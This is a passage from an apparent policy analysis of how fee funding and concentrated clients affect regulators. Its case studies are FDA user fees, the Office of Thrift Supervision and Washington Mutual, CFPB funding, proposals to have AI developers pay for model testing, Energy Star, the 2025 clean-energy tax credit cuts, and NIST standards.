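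Carpenter and colleagues then examined the safety of 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with the rest, accounting for the disease, the novelty of the drug and the company's experience. The odds of a new black box warning were 3.27 times as high for the near-deadline drugs, which would raise a 5 percent chance of a warning to about 15 percent. The odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. The near-deadline drugs also had more safety alerts. Companies withdrew particular doses or forms of them somewhat more often too, but that difference could have been due to chance.

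The main objection is that the drugs may differ. If reviewers approve the easy cases early and spend all the available time on doubtful ones, near-deadline drugs will have more problems even if nobody rushed. To address this, Carpenter and colleagues also compared near-deadline drugs with drugs approved at a similar point in their review before 1992, and found similar results. This comparison helps, but medicine and safety monitoring also changed between the two periods.

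Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed the 2012 findings in *Time Enough for Safety*. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also answered the 2008 study. They argued that the data contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious differences between the drugs. When they corrected the data and added controls, the link between deadlines and safety was neither robust nor statistically significant. The FDA's interest in this result is no reason to dismiss it. But there were so few withdrawals and warnings to study that the lack of a significant link is weak evidence that deadlines are harmless.

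Research from other countries makes the rushing explanation more plausible. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, studied informal deadlines, such as a national holiday or the end of a month. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, they found that 18.64 percent of approvals came in December, more than twice what an even spread would produce. Drugs approved before these informal deadlines later had more adverse effects, including hospitalizations and deaths. Regulators may still leave doubtful cases until the end of the year, so the study doesn't fully answer the objection about hard cases. But it suggests that approvals can bunch before a deadline, with worse results for patients, even when no company has paid for it.

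### Staff, deadlines and industry influence

The 1992 user fee law gave the FDA more staff, imposed deadlines on it and gave industry a say in its goals. Critics often treat user fees as one policy with one effect. Because all three changes began together, comparing review times or safety problems before and after 1992 can't separate their effects.

More staff probably made reviews faster. In the 2012 study, each additional employee at the drug center was associated with a roughly 0.1 percent higher chance of approval in any given month, apart from any effect of the deadlines. Compounded over 500 employees, that is an increase of about 65 percent, though rounding in the published figure makes this imprecise. The link may not be causal, because much else changed over the decades in which staffing rose. More reviewers could also make decisions safer by giving each application more attention,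 so evidence against the deadlines doesn't count against the fees. Congress could keep the fees and allow more time, or keep the deadlines and pay for the same reviewers with public money.

The strongest evidence is that deadlines affect when drugs are approved, because the peak in approvals moved when the deadline did. Deadlines plausibly also make approved drugs less safe, but this is unsettled. Even if they cause some harm, they may be worth having, because patients also suffer when a good drug arrives late. None of these studies compares the lives lost to rushed approvals with the lives saved by earlier ones.

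None of them measures industry influence either. The 57 negotiating sessions show that companies had far more access than patient groups, but not that they obtained goals the FDA or Congress would otherwise have rejected. Patient groups also wanted faster reviews in 1992. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that deadlines may have hurt both patients and drug companies, since a company gains little from a quick approval if it later has to withdraw the drug.

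The law's original limits on spending give more reason for concern. At first the FDA could use fees only to review applications, not to monitor drugs already on the market. Congress widened the permitted uses in the renewals of 1997, 2002 and 2007, and fees now help pay for safety monitoring too. The early rule fits the idea that an agency's priorities follow its clients' money, but it does not prove capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because Congress wrote the rule and could have simply wanted the FDA to spend the money on the backlog.

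To identify industry's influence, a researcher would need to know what deadlines the FDA would have chosen without the negotiations. The safety studies can't show this, because if a 10-month deadline leads to rushed approvals, it would presumably do so whether industry had asked for it or the FDA had chosen it alone.

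## The Office of Thrift Supervision and proposals to charge AI developers

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) oversaw American savings banks, known as thrifts, from 1989 to 2011, and the thrifts paid its costs. A thrift that disliked OTS could become a different kind of bank and pay a different supervisor. Drug companies also pay for most of the FDA's drug reviews, but they cannot switch to another agency.

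Some proposals for testing AI models would also have the companies pay for the testing. Most of the money would come from a handful of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, so a tester could come to depend on one of them as much as OTS depended on its largest thrift.

### How thrifts chose their supervisor

Congress created OTS after a wave of failures among thrifts, which mainly make home loans. According to the U.S. Treasury Department, OTS was a Treasury bureau but received no appropriation. Most of its income came from assessments that thrifts paid twice a year, based on their size, financial condition and complexity.

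A bank's charter, the license that lets it operate, determines who supervises it. OTS supervised thrifts, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), another fee-funded Treasury bureau, supervised national banks. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the 2008 crash, noted that both offices had bigger budgets when more institutions chose them.

Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve, defended letting banks choose their supervisor because the threat of losing banks discouraged "excessive regulation". Having a choice helps protect banks from unreasonable supervisors, but it also lets them avoid justified demands.

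In 2006 OTS stood to both lose and gain large institutions through this competition. Citigroup decided to move $174 billion of assets out of its thrifts and into a national bank, and Capital One announced a similar move. Then Countrywide, a giant mortgage lender, said it would give up its national bank charter and move $88.9 billion of assets under OTS supervision. The company said it wanted a single supervisor that understood housing. Others thought it also wanted gentler treatment under new federal guidelines on risky mortgages. American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* (2006) quoted a thrift executive who called OTS "a little more relaxed" than the other agencies.

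Countrywide's bank became a thrift on March 12, 2007, according to National Mortgage News' *Countrywide Thrift Conversion OK'd*. The following year, Countrywide ran out of financing and avoided bankruptcy only by selling itself to Bank of America. It had made many of its worst loans before the switch, and neither OCC nor OTS ever took public enforcement action against it. A lender could therefore choose its supervisor, but Countrywide's old supervisor might not have stopped the bad lending either.

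### Washington Mutual

Washington Mutual, a Seattle thrift with about $300 billion in assets, provided 12 to 15 percent of OTS's revenue from 2003 to 2008, according to a memo among the hearing exhibits in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010). OTS supervised about 765 thrifts in 2010. An equal share for each would have been 0.13 percent of revenue, so Washington Mutual paid roughly a hundred times that.

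OTS examiners warned the bank's board about careless lending every year from 2003 to 2008. In 2004 they found that the bank paid loan officers for the volume of their loans but not the quality. OTS closed the matter when the bank promised a new pay plan, but discovered a year later that the bank had not carried it out. Levin (2010) recounted in *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* that the bank found widespread fraud at one of its top loan offices in 2008, and that its own staff blamed the pay incentives.

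More senior OTS officials sometimes worked against tougher rules. While federal regulators were drafting the 2006 mortgage guidelines, OTS used data from Washington Mutual to argue for looser standards. Under the guidelines, lenders were supposed to check that borrowers could afford the full payments on a loan, not just low introductory ones. Washington Mutual calculated that this would cut its lending in one popular kind of mortgage by a third. Other regulators expected banks to comply immediately, but OTS gave its thrifts more than a year. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insured Washington Mutual's deposits, asked to check the bank's loan files against the guidelines, but OTS refused.

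*Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010), by the Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General, concluded that OTS should have lowered the bank's rating and taken formal enforcement action much sooner. It also faulted OTS for relying on the bank's own system to track whether the bank had fixed hundreds of problems. The bank held the second-best rating on a five-point scale until February 2008. OTS made it sign an agreement to correct its failings that September and closed it 18 days later, in the largest bank failure in American history.

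### Did the fees make OTS lenient?

In a 2007 email, OTS director John Reich told his staff that Washington Mutual's chief executive, "my largest constituent", wanted to have lunch. Levin, who chaired the Senate investigation, quoted this as evidence that OTS had forgotten whom it served. He left out the sentence's last word, "assetwise", which appears in the exhibit list. Reich may only have meant that Washington Mutual was the largest thrift he supervised by assets, though "constituent" is still an odd word for a company he was supposed to regulate.

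The subcommittee's 2011 final report, also titled *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, called it only "possible" that OTS went easy on the bank because the bank paid it about $30 million a year in fees and might change its charter. James Vanasek, the bank's former chief risk officer, speculated about whether OTS could have survived the bank's failure.

OTS may have been lenient with Washington Mutual for reasons other than the fees it received. The bank was profitable until 2007, and examiners found it hard to justify punishing a bank that was not losing money. The FDIC also did not challenge OTS's rating of the bank until 2008. After reviewing 17 failed institutions, the Treasury's inspector general testified that weak enforcement by OTS was "not unique" to Washington Mutual. If OTS was also lenient with thrifts that paid it little, Washington Mutual's fees cannot fully explain the leniency.

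OTS could probably have afforded to lose the money, too. It had $282 million when it handed over its funds in 2011, more than the $232 million it spent in fiscal year 2010. If its reserves were anything like that large in 2007, they could have replaced Washington Mutual's fees for years. But officials may care about the size of their agency as well as its solvency, and Reich was expanding OTS. Its *Fiscal Year 2008 Annual Report* (2008) shows that revenue rose from $181.7 million in 2004 to $267.3 million in 2008, while staff grew from 882 to 1,069.

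The best evidence that incentives mattered is the contrast with the FDIC, whose analysts rated the bank as riskier than OTS did. If the bank's failure had left depositors short, the FDIC would have had to pay them from an insurance fund of only about $45 billion. But insuring deposits is a different job from supervising a bank, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the fees. OTS's use of the bank's data to weaken the mortgage guidelines is stronger evidence of capture, in Carpenter and Moss's sense, than the bank's share of OTS's budget.

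The Los Angeles Times' *WaMu failed because of run on bank, former regulatory chief says* reported that Reich blamed the failure on a bank run. Depositors withdrew about $17 billion in eight days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt. The run explains why WaMu failed that week, but the inspectors general blamed the failure itself on the bank's risky lending.

### The end of OTS

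The Senate investigators' findings fit a widespread view of OTS as a captured agency, and The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision* (2011) summarised them in those terms. Congress had voted to abolish OTS before the investigators published their final report, as part of the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, its main response to the financial crisis. OTS's duties moved to OCC, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve on July 21, 2011, and the office ceased to exist 90 days later. OCC took 670 OTS employees and the FDIC took 95, according to the Treasury, Federal Reserve and FDIC Offices of Inspector General's *Status of the Transfer of Office of Thrift Supervision Functions* (2011).

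The supervision of thrifts therefore survived, as the work of closed agencies often does. Congress also did not reject fee funding, since OCC, which took over most of the work, was also funded by fees. But the thrifts' fees had not given OTS lasting protection. In late 2006 American Banker expected Washington Mutual and Countrywide to be among OTS's four largest thrifts. By the end of 2008 Washington Mutual had failed and Bank of America owned Countrywide, so neither was around to defend OTS when Congress decided its future. If an agency's few large clients collapse, it can lose its income and its best lobbyists at the same time, and the collapse may also discredit the agency.

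### A consumer bureau that takes no industry money

The Dodd-Frank Act also created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates loans and other financial services sold to households. The bureau requests money from the Federal Reserve every quarter, up to a legal cap, so it needs neither fees from lenders nor an annual appropriation. The cap rose from $598 million in fiscal year 2013 to $785 million in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

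Trade groups for payday lenders challenged this arrangement in court, arguing that it evaded Congress's constitutional control over spending. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected their argument by seven votes to two. It held that a law counts as an appropriation under the Constitution if it authorises spending from a particular source for particular purposes.

Congress still changed the formula after the ruling. In 2025 Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee proposed cutting the cap to zero, but the Senate parliamentarian ruled that this could not go in a budget bill. The final law lowered the cap from 12 percent to 6.5 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *Budget bill includes huge cuts to CFPB budget* (2025) explained. This cut the maximum for fiscal year 2025 from $823 million to $446 million. The bureau had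 requested $729.4 million the year before, according to Orrick's *Congress reduces CFPB's budget request cap following passage of reconciliation bill* (2025).

The lower cap made little immediate difference because the Trump administration was already planning to shrink the bureau. Mogilnicki and Bartholomew (2025) predicted this in *What's Next For CFPB After 'Big Beautiful' Funding Cuts*, adding that a later Democratic administration would have several ways to repair the damage. The Trump administration also tried to fire nearly two-thirds of the staff, but in June 2026 a federal appeals court sided with the bureau's union and blocked the firings (Berry, 2026, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*). In September a federal judge ruled that the administration had acted unlawfully by trying to halt the bureau's funding. Two other judges had reached similar decisions (Berry,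 2026, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*).

The bureau's future is still in dispute. Its acting director, Russell Vought, told a House panel in July that it should not "exist in its current form", according to Law360's *'Bind Our Agency'*. Two senior House Republicans have proposed making it depend on congressional appropriations (Heltman (2026), in *House Republicans debut CFPB reform package*). All 11 Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee back a bill to restore and secure its funding (Berry (2026), in *Senate Dems introduce bill to fully restore CFPB funding*).

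Lenders can't threaten to withhold money from the CFPB, but many would like to see it weakened. Its benefits are spread over millions of borrowers, which makes it a case of entrepreneurial politics. So far its union and the courts have done more to keep it open than any organised group of borrowers. Industry fees might not have protected it, because lenders dislike its rules and would probably have fought them even if they were funding it.

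### Proposals to make AI developers pay

The US AI center depends on appropriations. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a way to pay for outside testing with industry money. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, who wrote the paper, object that claims about the safety of AI systems still rest on tests that developers run themselves or buy from a company they choose.

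Garcia and Siegel Singh want Congress to create a federal clearinghouse between the developer and the tester. It would accredit private auditors that meet minimum standards, subject to government oversight. Developers who opted in would pay fees to support the system, and the clearinghouse would assign their auditors. An auditor who reported bad news would therefore not risk losing a client the way OTS risked losing a thrift.

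Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. But the clearinghouse would itself be a federal body, so a president who could control its leaders might influence which auditors it accredited and where it sent them.

Other proposals give developers more choice. In 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy their services. Companies could choose among the regulators, and Hadfield and Clark hoped this competition would produce better methods of regulation. The government would revoke the licenses of regulators that failed to meet its goals. The choice of regulator resembles the one between OTS and OCC, and the plan would need a government willing to punish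 a lenient regulator before a disaster.

Legislators have tried both fees and private evaluators. An early version of California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of large AI models, would have created a Frontier Model Division and let it charge developers fees. The division could have spent the fees only after the legislature appropriated them. Legislators removed the division before passing the bill, which the governor then vetoed. The European Union's AI Act requires outside assessment of some high-risk systems and generally lets the provider choose the assessor.

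### What happens when one payer leaves

Suppose an AI testing agency has a budget of $100 million and splits the cost equally among the companies that pay for it.

| | Five payers | 500 payers |
|---|---|---|
| **Each company's fee** | $20 million | $200,000 |
| **Income lost if one leaves** | 20% | 0.2% |
| **Increase in each remaining fee to fill the gap** | $5 million | About $400 |

With five payers, the agency would lose a fifth of its income if one left, a larger share than OTS got from Washington Mutual. Making up the loss would raise the other four companies' fees by 25 percent, which might persuade another to leave. A voluntary system could collapse this way even if no company was trying to influence a test. A merger or bankruptcy would have the same effect as a company choosing to leave.

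The 500 companies would have much less power over the agency, but the free-rider problem would also make them less useful to it in a budget fight. An agency with few payers therefore gets stronger defenders, but they are also better able to threaten it. Real fees would probably be unequal, and if they rose with a developer's size, the largest might pay well over a fifth of the total.

### Would better rules have helped OTS?

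Congress could make the fee compulsory and set the formula in law. Developers could then no longer quit after a bad result, as they could under the clearinghouse's opt-in fee. But OTS's fees were also compulsory, and a thrift could stop paying them by giving up its thrift status. A compulsory AI fee would work better if it applied to every developer selling advanced models in the country, so that a company could not avoid it by changing its legal form or moving its headquarters.

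Companies that can't avoid a fee can still challenge it. Under its Digital Services Act, the European Union charges very large online platforms for their own supervision. Meta and TikTok sued over their fees, and in September 2025 an EU court annulled the decisions setting those fees because the European Commission had put its calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act. The court left the fees in place temporarily so the Commission could correct the mistake. A legislature can also cut a funding formula it wrote into law, as the CFPB's experience shows.

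Taking away the choice of evaluator addresses the problem with OTS more directly. Countrywide could not have moved to a supervisor it preferred if the law had assigned it one. But as Greenspan pointed out, a company might then be stuck with an incompetent or unfair evaluator. A right of appeal or rotating auditors on a fixed schedule would help without letting the company pick the replacement.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports combining assigned auditors with pooled money. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Working with regulators, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly selected a group of factories, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories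 they audited polluted less. Because the researchers changed several things together, the experiment can't show how much pooling the money contributed. Measuring pollution is also easier than judging whether an AI model is dangerous, so an honest AI auditor could still miss a serious problem.

Pooling protects an individual auditor better than it protects whoever runs the pool. OTS already pooled its assessments, so no examiner's pay came directly from Washington Mutual, but the agency's managers had to worry about the total collected. A clearinghouse with five payers would have the same weakness, even if its auditors never knew who had paid how much.

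A public funding floor would reduce that weakness. If Congress provided $60 million of the $100 million budget and five developers paid $8 million each, losing one would remove 8 percent of the agency's income instead of 20. A reserve would give the agency time to find other money. But Congress would have to provide its $60 million every year. A funding trigger like the FDA's would give developers a reason to defend that money. It would also let a hostile Congress stop all $40 million in fees by cutting its contribution slightly below the floor.

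## Energy Star and the clean-energy tax credits in 2025

In 2025 the Trump administration tried to end Energy Star, a government label for energy-efficient products, and Republicans in Congress set out to repeal the clean-energy tax credits that Democrats had passed in 2022. Businesses lobbied to keep both. Energy Star kept its funding, but Congress ended the tax credits for wind, solar and electric vehicles early. It kept the credit for existing nuclear plants and made the one for carbon capture more generous.

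### A label with unlikely friends

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started Energy Star in 1992, under a Republican president. A manufacturer can put the blue Energy Star logo on a refrigerator or computer if an independent body certifies that it uses less energy than comparable products. The program also certifies buildings and runs Portfolio Manager, software that tracks a building's energy use. Nearly a quarter of U.S. commercial buildings use Portfolio Manager, and almost 50 municipalities and a few states rely on it to enforce their efficiency rules, according to Mother Jones' *The Unlikely Coalition Fighting to Keep Energy Star Labels on Your Appliances* (2025). Energy Star costs about $32 million a year, which supporters quoted by Facilities Dive put at less than 1 percent of EPA's spending.

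President Trump's 2025 budget proposal included no funding for Energy Star. EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, favored handing the program to a private organisation and doubted the agency's estimate that it had saved Americans more than $500 billion since 1992. The Public's Radio's *Energy Star has emerged stronger after Trump's EPA tried to end it* reports that more than 1,000 manufacturers, home builders, advocacy groups and local governments signed a letter in April 2025 asking the administration to keep the program.

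Some of the program's defenders usually fight environmental rules. The American Chemistry Council regularly opposes EPA's regulation of power plants. The National Multifamily Housing Council, which represents apartment owners, asked the administration in March 2025 to roll back a long list of efficiency standards but wanted to keep Portfolio Manager. These positions are consistent, because an efficiency standard costs a landlord money whether or not tenants care about it, while a landlord who sees no profit in a voluntary label can ignore it. Many landlords do profit from the label. A study cited by Mother Jones found that rents rose after an office building earned it, even though the building's utility costs stayed the same.

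Energy Star therefore had thousands of organised beneficiaries and harmed hardly anyone. Most calls to end or privatise it came from conservative and libertarian groups, such as the Heritage Foundation and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which objected to the government's role but were not particularly harmed by the program themselves.

### Congress kept the money, and the administration moved the program

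More than 30 business groups, including the National Association of Manufacturers, told legislators that the law already made Energy Star a federal program and asked them not to let a private scheme replace it. In January 2026 Congress gave the program just over $33 million, slightly more than in fiscal year 2024, as part of a budget package that passed the House 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15. Legislators wrote the amount into the budget law, which made it harder for EPA to spend the money on something else.

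Energy Star's defenders could not make EPA keep the program's staff. The program lost leaders and ordinary employees in the agency's reorganisation, and the U.S. Green Building Council, one of the defenders, said this had slowed the certification of new products. In March 2026 the administration moved the program to the Department of Energy, according to Bloomberg Government's *EPA’s Popular Energy Star Program Moved to Energy Department* (2026). The department's budget request for 2027 had no line for it, according to Utility Dive's *Congress presses DOE’s Wright on Energy Star, permitting reform* (2026).

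The program's business users accepted the move. The Real Estate Roundtable, a lobby for large property owners, had opposed privatisation but welcomed the program's transfer to the Department of Energy, according to its article *RER and Broad Coalition Urge Congress to Direct ENERGY STAR Funding*. Its members needed the software to keep working and did not much mind which department ran it. On October 29 the Roundtable led another coalition, which included the American Gas Association, in asking Congress to give at least $33 million directly to the department. The House Appropriations Committee had proposed sending about the same amount through EPA, according to ASME's *Congress Considers Future of ENERGY STAR as DOE Transition Begins*.

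The transfer is due to finish by July 2027, but the program's current funding expires on December 11, 2026. Congress could extend that funding with a stopgap law. During the previous year's budget talks, the Green Building Council warned that a full-year stopgap would probably not set amounts for most programs, so officials could cut Energy Star without a vote.

### The bet on Republican districts

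The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 created or expanded 20 tax credits for clean energy and efficiency, worth up to $730 billion over ten years by one estimate. Every Republican in Congress voted against it. Its sponsors chose subsidies over a carbon tax partly because they expected new factories and jobs to give companies, workers and local politicians a reason to defend the law, even in places that voted Republican.

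Much of the investment went to Republican districts. The Inflation Reduction Act's manufacturing credit pays companies for making solar, wind and battery parts in the United States. Of the 20 congressional districts due to receive the most investment linked to the credit, 17 had Republican representatives, according to figures in The Spokesman-Review. In January 2025, *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy subsidies* (Mihan and Fankhauser, 2025) identified 32 House Republicans who might oppose full repeal, based partly on the money reaching their districts.

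That March, 21 House Republicans (2025) wrote to the chairman of the tax committee to defend the credits. They argued that companies had planned investments around a ten-year schedule and that early repeal would raise electricity bills. The previous summer, 18 House Republicans had publicly opposed repeal (ESG Dive, 2025). But the signers of the new letter did not insist on keeping any particular credit, and they accepted "targeted and pragmatic" changes. Within days, one of them, Buddy Carter of Georgia, told a reporter that the credits were "not a red line" for him (Brugger, 2025, *Green credits not a hill to die on for supportive Republicans*).

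The industry also increased its lobbying. Axios (2025) reported that the American Clean Power Association, which represents wind, solar and storage companies, spent $3.8 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025. That was more than seven times its spending in the first quarter and its highest quarterly total since at least 1999.

The House passed the final bill by 218 votes to 214, so a handful of the 21 could have stopped it, but none did. According to Breakthrough Journal's *After the Green Vortex*, all 17 Republicans from the districts with the most manufacturing investment voted for the bill, as did all 14 signers of the 2024 letter who were still in Congress. The essay notes that those members cared more about other parts of the package, including the state and local tax deduction and the future of Medicaid.

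### What the 2025 law cut and what it kept

President Trump signed the law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, on July 4, 2025. The estimates below come from the Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025) and cover fiscal years 2026 to 2033.

| Credit | Savings if fully repealed (2023 estimate) | Savings under the 2025 law | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
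| **Clean electricity investment** | $90.5 billion | $136.7 billion | Early end for wind and solar |
| **Clean electricity production** | $25.2 billion | $15.5 billion | Early end for wind and solar |
| **Existing nuclear plants** | $24.9 billion | None | New limits on foreign ties |
| **Carbon capture** | $27.6 billion | None; costs $10.9 billion more | Higher credit for reused carbon |
| **Clean-energy manufacturing** | $100.8 billion | $48.8 billion | Early end for wind parts, new credit for steelmaking coal |

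The two columns of savings are only roughly comparable, because the estimators changed their methods and assumptions from one set of estimates to the next. Restricting the investment credit can therefore appear to save more than repealing it.

To claim the credit, new wind and solar projects had to begin construction before July 5, 2026, or start producing power before 2028. Nuclear, geothermal and other zero-emission plants can claim the full credit if they begin construction before 2033. The Congressional Research Service notes in a companion paper that the law also repealed three credits for electric vehicles.

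Cost helps explain these choices, since Republicans needed money for tax cuts and the electricity investment credit was one of the largest targets. But cost does not explain why Congress spared the credit for existing nuclear plants. Repealing that credit would have saved almost exactly as much as repealing the clean electricity production credit, which Congress cut heavily.

The age of a clientele explains even less. The federal government has subsidised renewable energy through tax credits for nearly 50 years, and wind and solar companies had experienced lobbyists, but they also had experienced opponents. The American Energy Alliance's *Repeal the IRA in the Reconciliation Bill* (2025) recalls the group's long campaign against the wind credit and complains that the 2022 law revived a subsidy that the wind lobby had agreed to phase out a decade earlier. The credit for existing nuclear plants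 was only three years old, but the plants were much older and, according to C2ES's *Setbacks and Silver Linings* (2025), employed more than 70,000 people. An established industry can defend a new benefit, and the long history of the wind and solar credits may only have given their opponents time to organise.

Partisan image fits the pattern better. Trump's energy secretary, Chris Wright, pleaded with Congress to protect support for nuclear power, and House Republicans then softened their bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Final House GOP megabill accelerates clean energy cuts, with relief for nuclear*. The oil industry supported carbon capture, and the American Petroleum Institute lobbied on that credit. Congress cut the technologies that Republicans associated with Democratic climate policy, rather than everything that reduces greenhouse gas emissions, as nuclear power and carbon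 capture both do.

Geothermal power and battery storage complicate this account. Neither had the nuclear industry's workforce or the oil industry's lobbyists, and the storage companies shared a trade association with wind and solar. Yet geothermal and storage kept their credits into the 2030s. C2ES groups them with nuclear power as technologies that make the electricity grid more reliable, and Republicans could support them on those grounds.

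The manufacturing credit most directly tested the sponsors' bet, because its factories were concentrated in Republican districts. Congress cut the credit's projected cost by about half, so the factories may have partly protected it. But support ended sooner for wind components than for batteries and solar panels. Battery makers also lost some customers when the same law repealed the credits for buying electric cars.

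Congress made the cuts easier to accept by letting projects that began construction before 2025 keep their old credits and giving others a year to start. The companies with the most money sunk in existing plants therefore had less to lose from the bill than companies still planning theirs. In Patashnik's account of why reforms last, investments like these should make a reform harder to reverse. A legislature can avoid much of that difficulty by ending a benefit only for projects nobody has started.

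### Who got the credit for the factories

Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley (2026), in *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns*, tested whether people near the new projects knew who had paid for them. They surveyed 5,026 adults in 2024, measured how far each lived from the nearest new project, and compared people within the same state, adjusting for local differences such as income and past votes. The closest fifth of respondents were six to seven percentage points more likely than the farthest fifth to have noticed a project, but no more likely to credit President Biden. The study could have missed a small effect on credit for Biden, but it rules out one larger than about seven points.

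Governors got more of the credit than the Biden administration did. They made public statements about roughly two-thirds of 327 manufacturing projects, while the administration did so for about half. Companies spread their thanks widely, mentioning governors and local officials most often. In the Heatmap podcast interview *A New Theory About Why Biden's Big Climate Law Failed*, Gazmararian recalled asking a local politician in West Virginia who was responsible for a new battery plant. The politician laughed and named Baby Dog, the governor's pet, which attended ribbon-cuttings.

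Claiming more credit might have backfired. Gazmararian argued that putting Biden's name on a factory in a Republican area could have turned neighbors against it. Biden's officials seem to have shared this worry, since they mentioned the bipartisan infrastructure law of 2021 more often than the Inflation Reduction Act. But few voters will defend a law if they don't know that it produced the benefits they see.

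The Kleinman Center's *Breaking Down or Charging Up*, by the political scientists Parrish Bergquist and Michael Shepherd, examines the problem in two communities with new Ford battery plants. The Kentucky plant was supposed to bring 5,000 jobs, one for every 22 people in its county. Local leaders welcomed both plants but expected them to go ahead whatever Congress did, because Ford had already invested so much. One group said of the incentives, "What we've got, the money we need, it's in place." In December 2025 Ford announced that it would move both plants away from electric vehicles and lay off many of the Kentucky workers.

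Opponents organised faster than supporters. Most of the future factory workers had not yet been hired, so they could not campaign for the plants, while residents who disliked the construction already lived nearby. In Marshall Township, Michigan, three challengers who attacked local officials for supporting the plant won their primary in August 2024. There was no such revolt in Kentucky, perhaps because the state had bought the land long before and there was no local official to vote out. Leaders of electricians' and builders' unions understood what federal policy had done for them, but one leader had trouble convincing his members that Trump would undo that policy.

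This investment did not change many votes. Bergquist and Shepherd found no gain for the Democratic presidential candidate in counties with new clean-energy factories. *Green Industrial Policy in the Voting Booth* (2026) compared counties that received investment with similar ones that did not, and found no consistent reward or punishment in presidential, congressional or governors' elections. Earlier research had found that voters punish governments for major climate reforms, so avoiding a penalty was a modest success.

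*Green Subsidies and Local Transitions* (2026) found more encouraging results. The 2022 law paid a bonus for projects in "energy communities", places that had depended on fossil fuels. These places attracted 33 percent more renewable investment than comparable counties, and support for renewable energy policies rose where investment did, especially among Republicans. This is consistent with the other studies, because a Republican who likes the new wind farm may come to favor wind subsidies without crediting Biden or voting for a Democrat. The change in opinion could help a future law, but it was too late or too weak to save this one.

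### When party matters more than the district

Patashnik argued in *Limiting Policy Backlash* (2019) that polarisation and close competition between the parties had made policies for consumers and other poorly organised groups more vulnerable to organised opponents. The 2025 law suggests that the problem extends to policies with well-organised corporate beneficiaries. A Republican who defended the credits risked helping to preserve a Democratic law and angering the party's leaders, and could expect little gratitude from voters, most of whom did not connect the local factory with the law. Bergquist and Shepherd found that Republican legislators from the areas with the Ford plants instead attacked electric-vehicle policy, pointing to China's dominance of the supply chain and weak demand for the cars.

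Gazmararian and colleagues think that feedback from such investments is more likely to come through interest groups than voters, because a company can easily see what a tax change will cost it. Companies lobbied at record levels in 2025, which supports the view that they will make the effort, but their lobbying had limited effect on legislators who feared their party more than the companies. The same lobbying might have worked better in a Congress where Democrats held one chamber.

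Energy Star did better partly because it avoided this conflict, but also because it was very cheap. Restricting the clean electricity investment credit saves an average of $17 billion a year, about 500 times Energy Star's budget. Legislative procedure mattered too. Republicans passed the tax law through a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, and senators had to accept or reject the whole package. The appropriations bill that funded Energy Star needed Democratic votes to reach the Senate's usual threshold of 60.

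One small tax credit helps separate these explanations. Builders could claim up to $2,500 for a home that met certain Energy Star standards, or $5,000 for a more efficient one. The 2025 law ended this credit for homes acquired after June 30, 2026. An amendment to keep it failed by 49 votes to 51, according to the *Summary of Select Clean Energy Provisions in the Senate-Passed Budget Reconciliation Bill* from Sen. Shaheen's office. Six months later Congress funded the label by a wide margin. Both votes involved the same builders and the same label, so the strength of the clientele cannot account for the difference. The tax credit cost far more than the label and came up for a vote in a bill that one party could pass alone.

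## The users of NIST standards and NIST's AI work

Most companies that benefit from NIST use the standards and guidelines it publishes for free, most of which are voluntary, but never receive a grant or a visit from one of its manufacturing centers. These users far outnumber the centers' clients, and their trade associations defended NIST in March 2025. NIST's AI testing center might hope to share in that support, although it gives most of these companies nothing directly.

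### How a voluntary standard gains users

NIST first published its Cybersecurity Framework in 2014. The 2024 version lists 106 outcomes, such as keeping an inventory of hardware, under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. A company records which outcomes it achieves now and which it wants to achieve, then plans how to close the gap. A 2017 executive order required federal agencies to use the framework, but its use is voluntary for private companies.

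Many companies use the NIST Cybersecurity Framework because other people have built on it. A bank worried about its suppliers' security can write the framework into their contracts. Auditors sell assessments based on it, insurers can ask about it before they issue a policy, and software firms can advertise which of its outcomes their products help with. In 2018 Ohio gave companies a defense against some data-breach lawsuits if their security reasonably conformed to the framework or another recognized standard. Each use makes the framework more convenient for the next company, because its customers, auditors and lawyers already know it.

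Replacing the framework would therefore be expensive. Suppose a bank has 300 suppliers whose contracts mention it, and amending each contract takes ten hours at $150 an hour. Switching to another standard would cost the bank $450,000 in contract changes alone, which wouldn't make anything more secure. This is the lock-in that Pierson described, but it protects the document more than it protects the agency that wrote it. If Congress closed NIST tomorrow, the bank could keep using the 2024 version for years.

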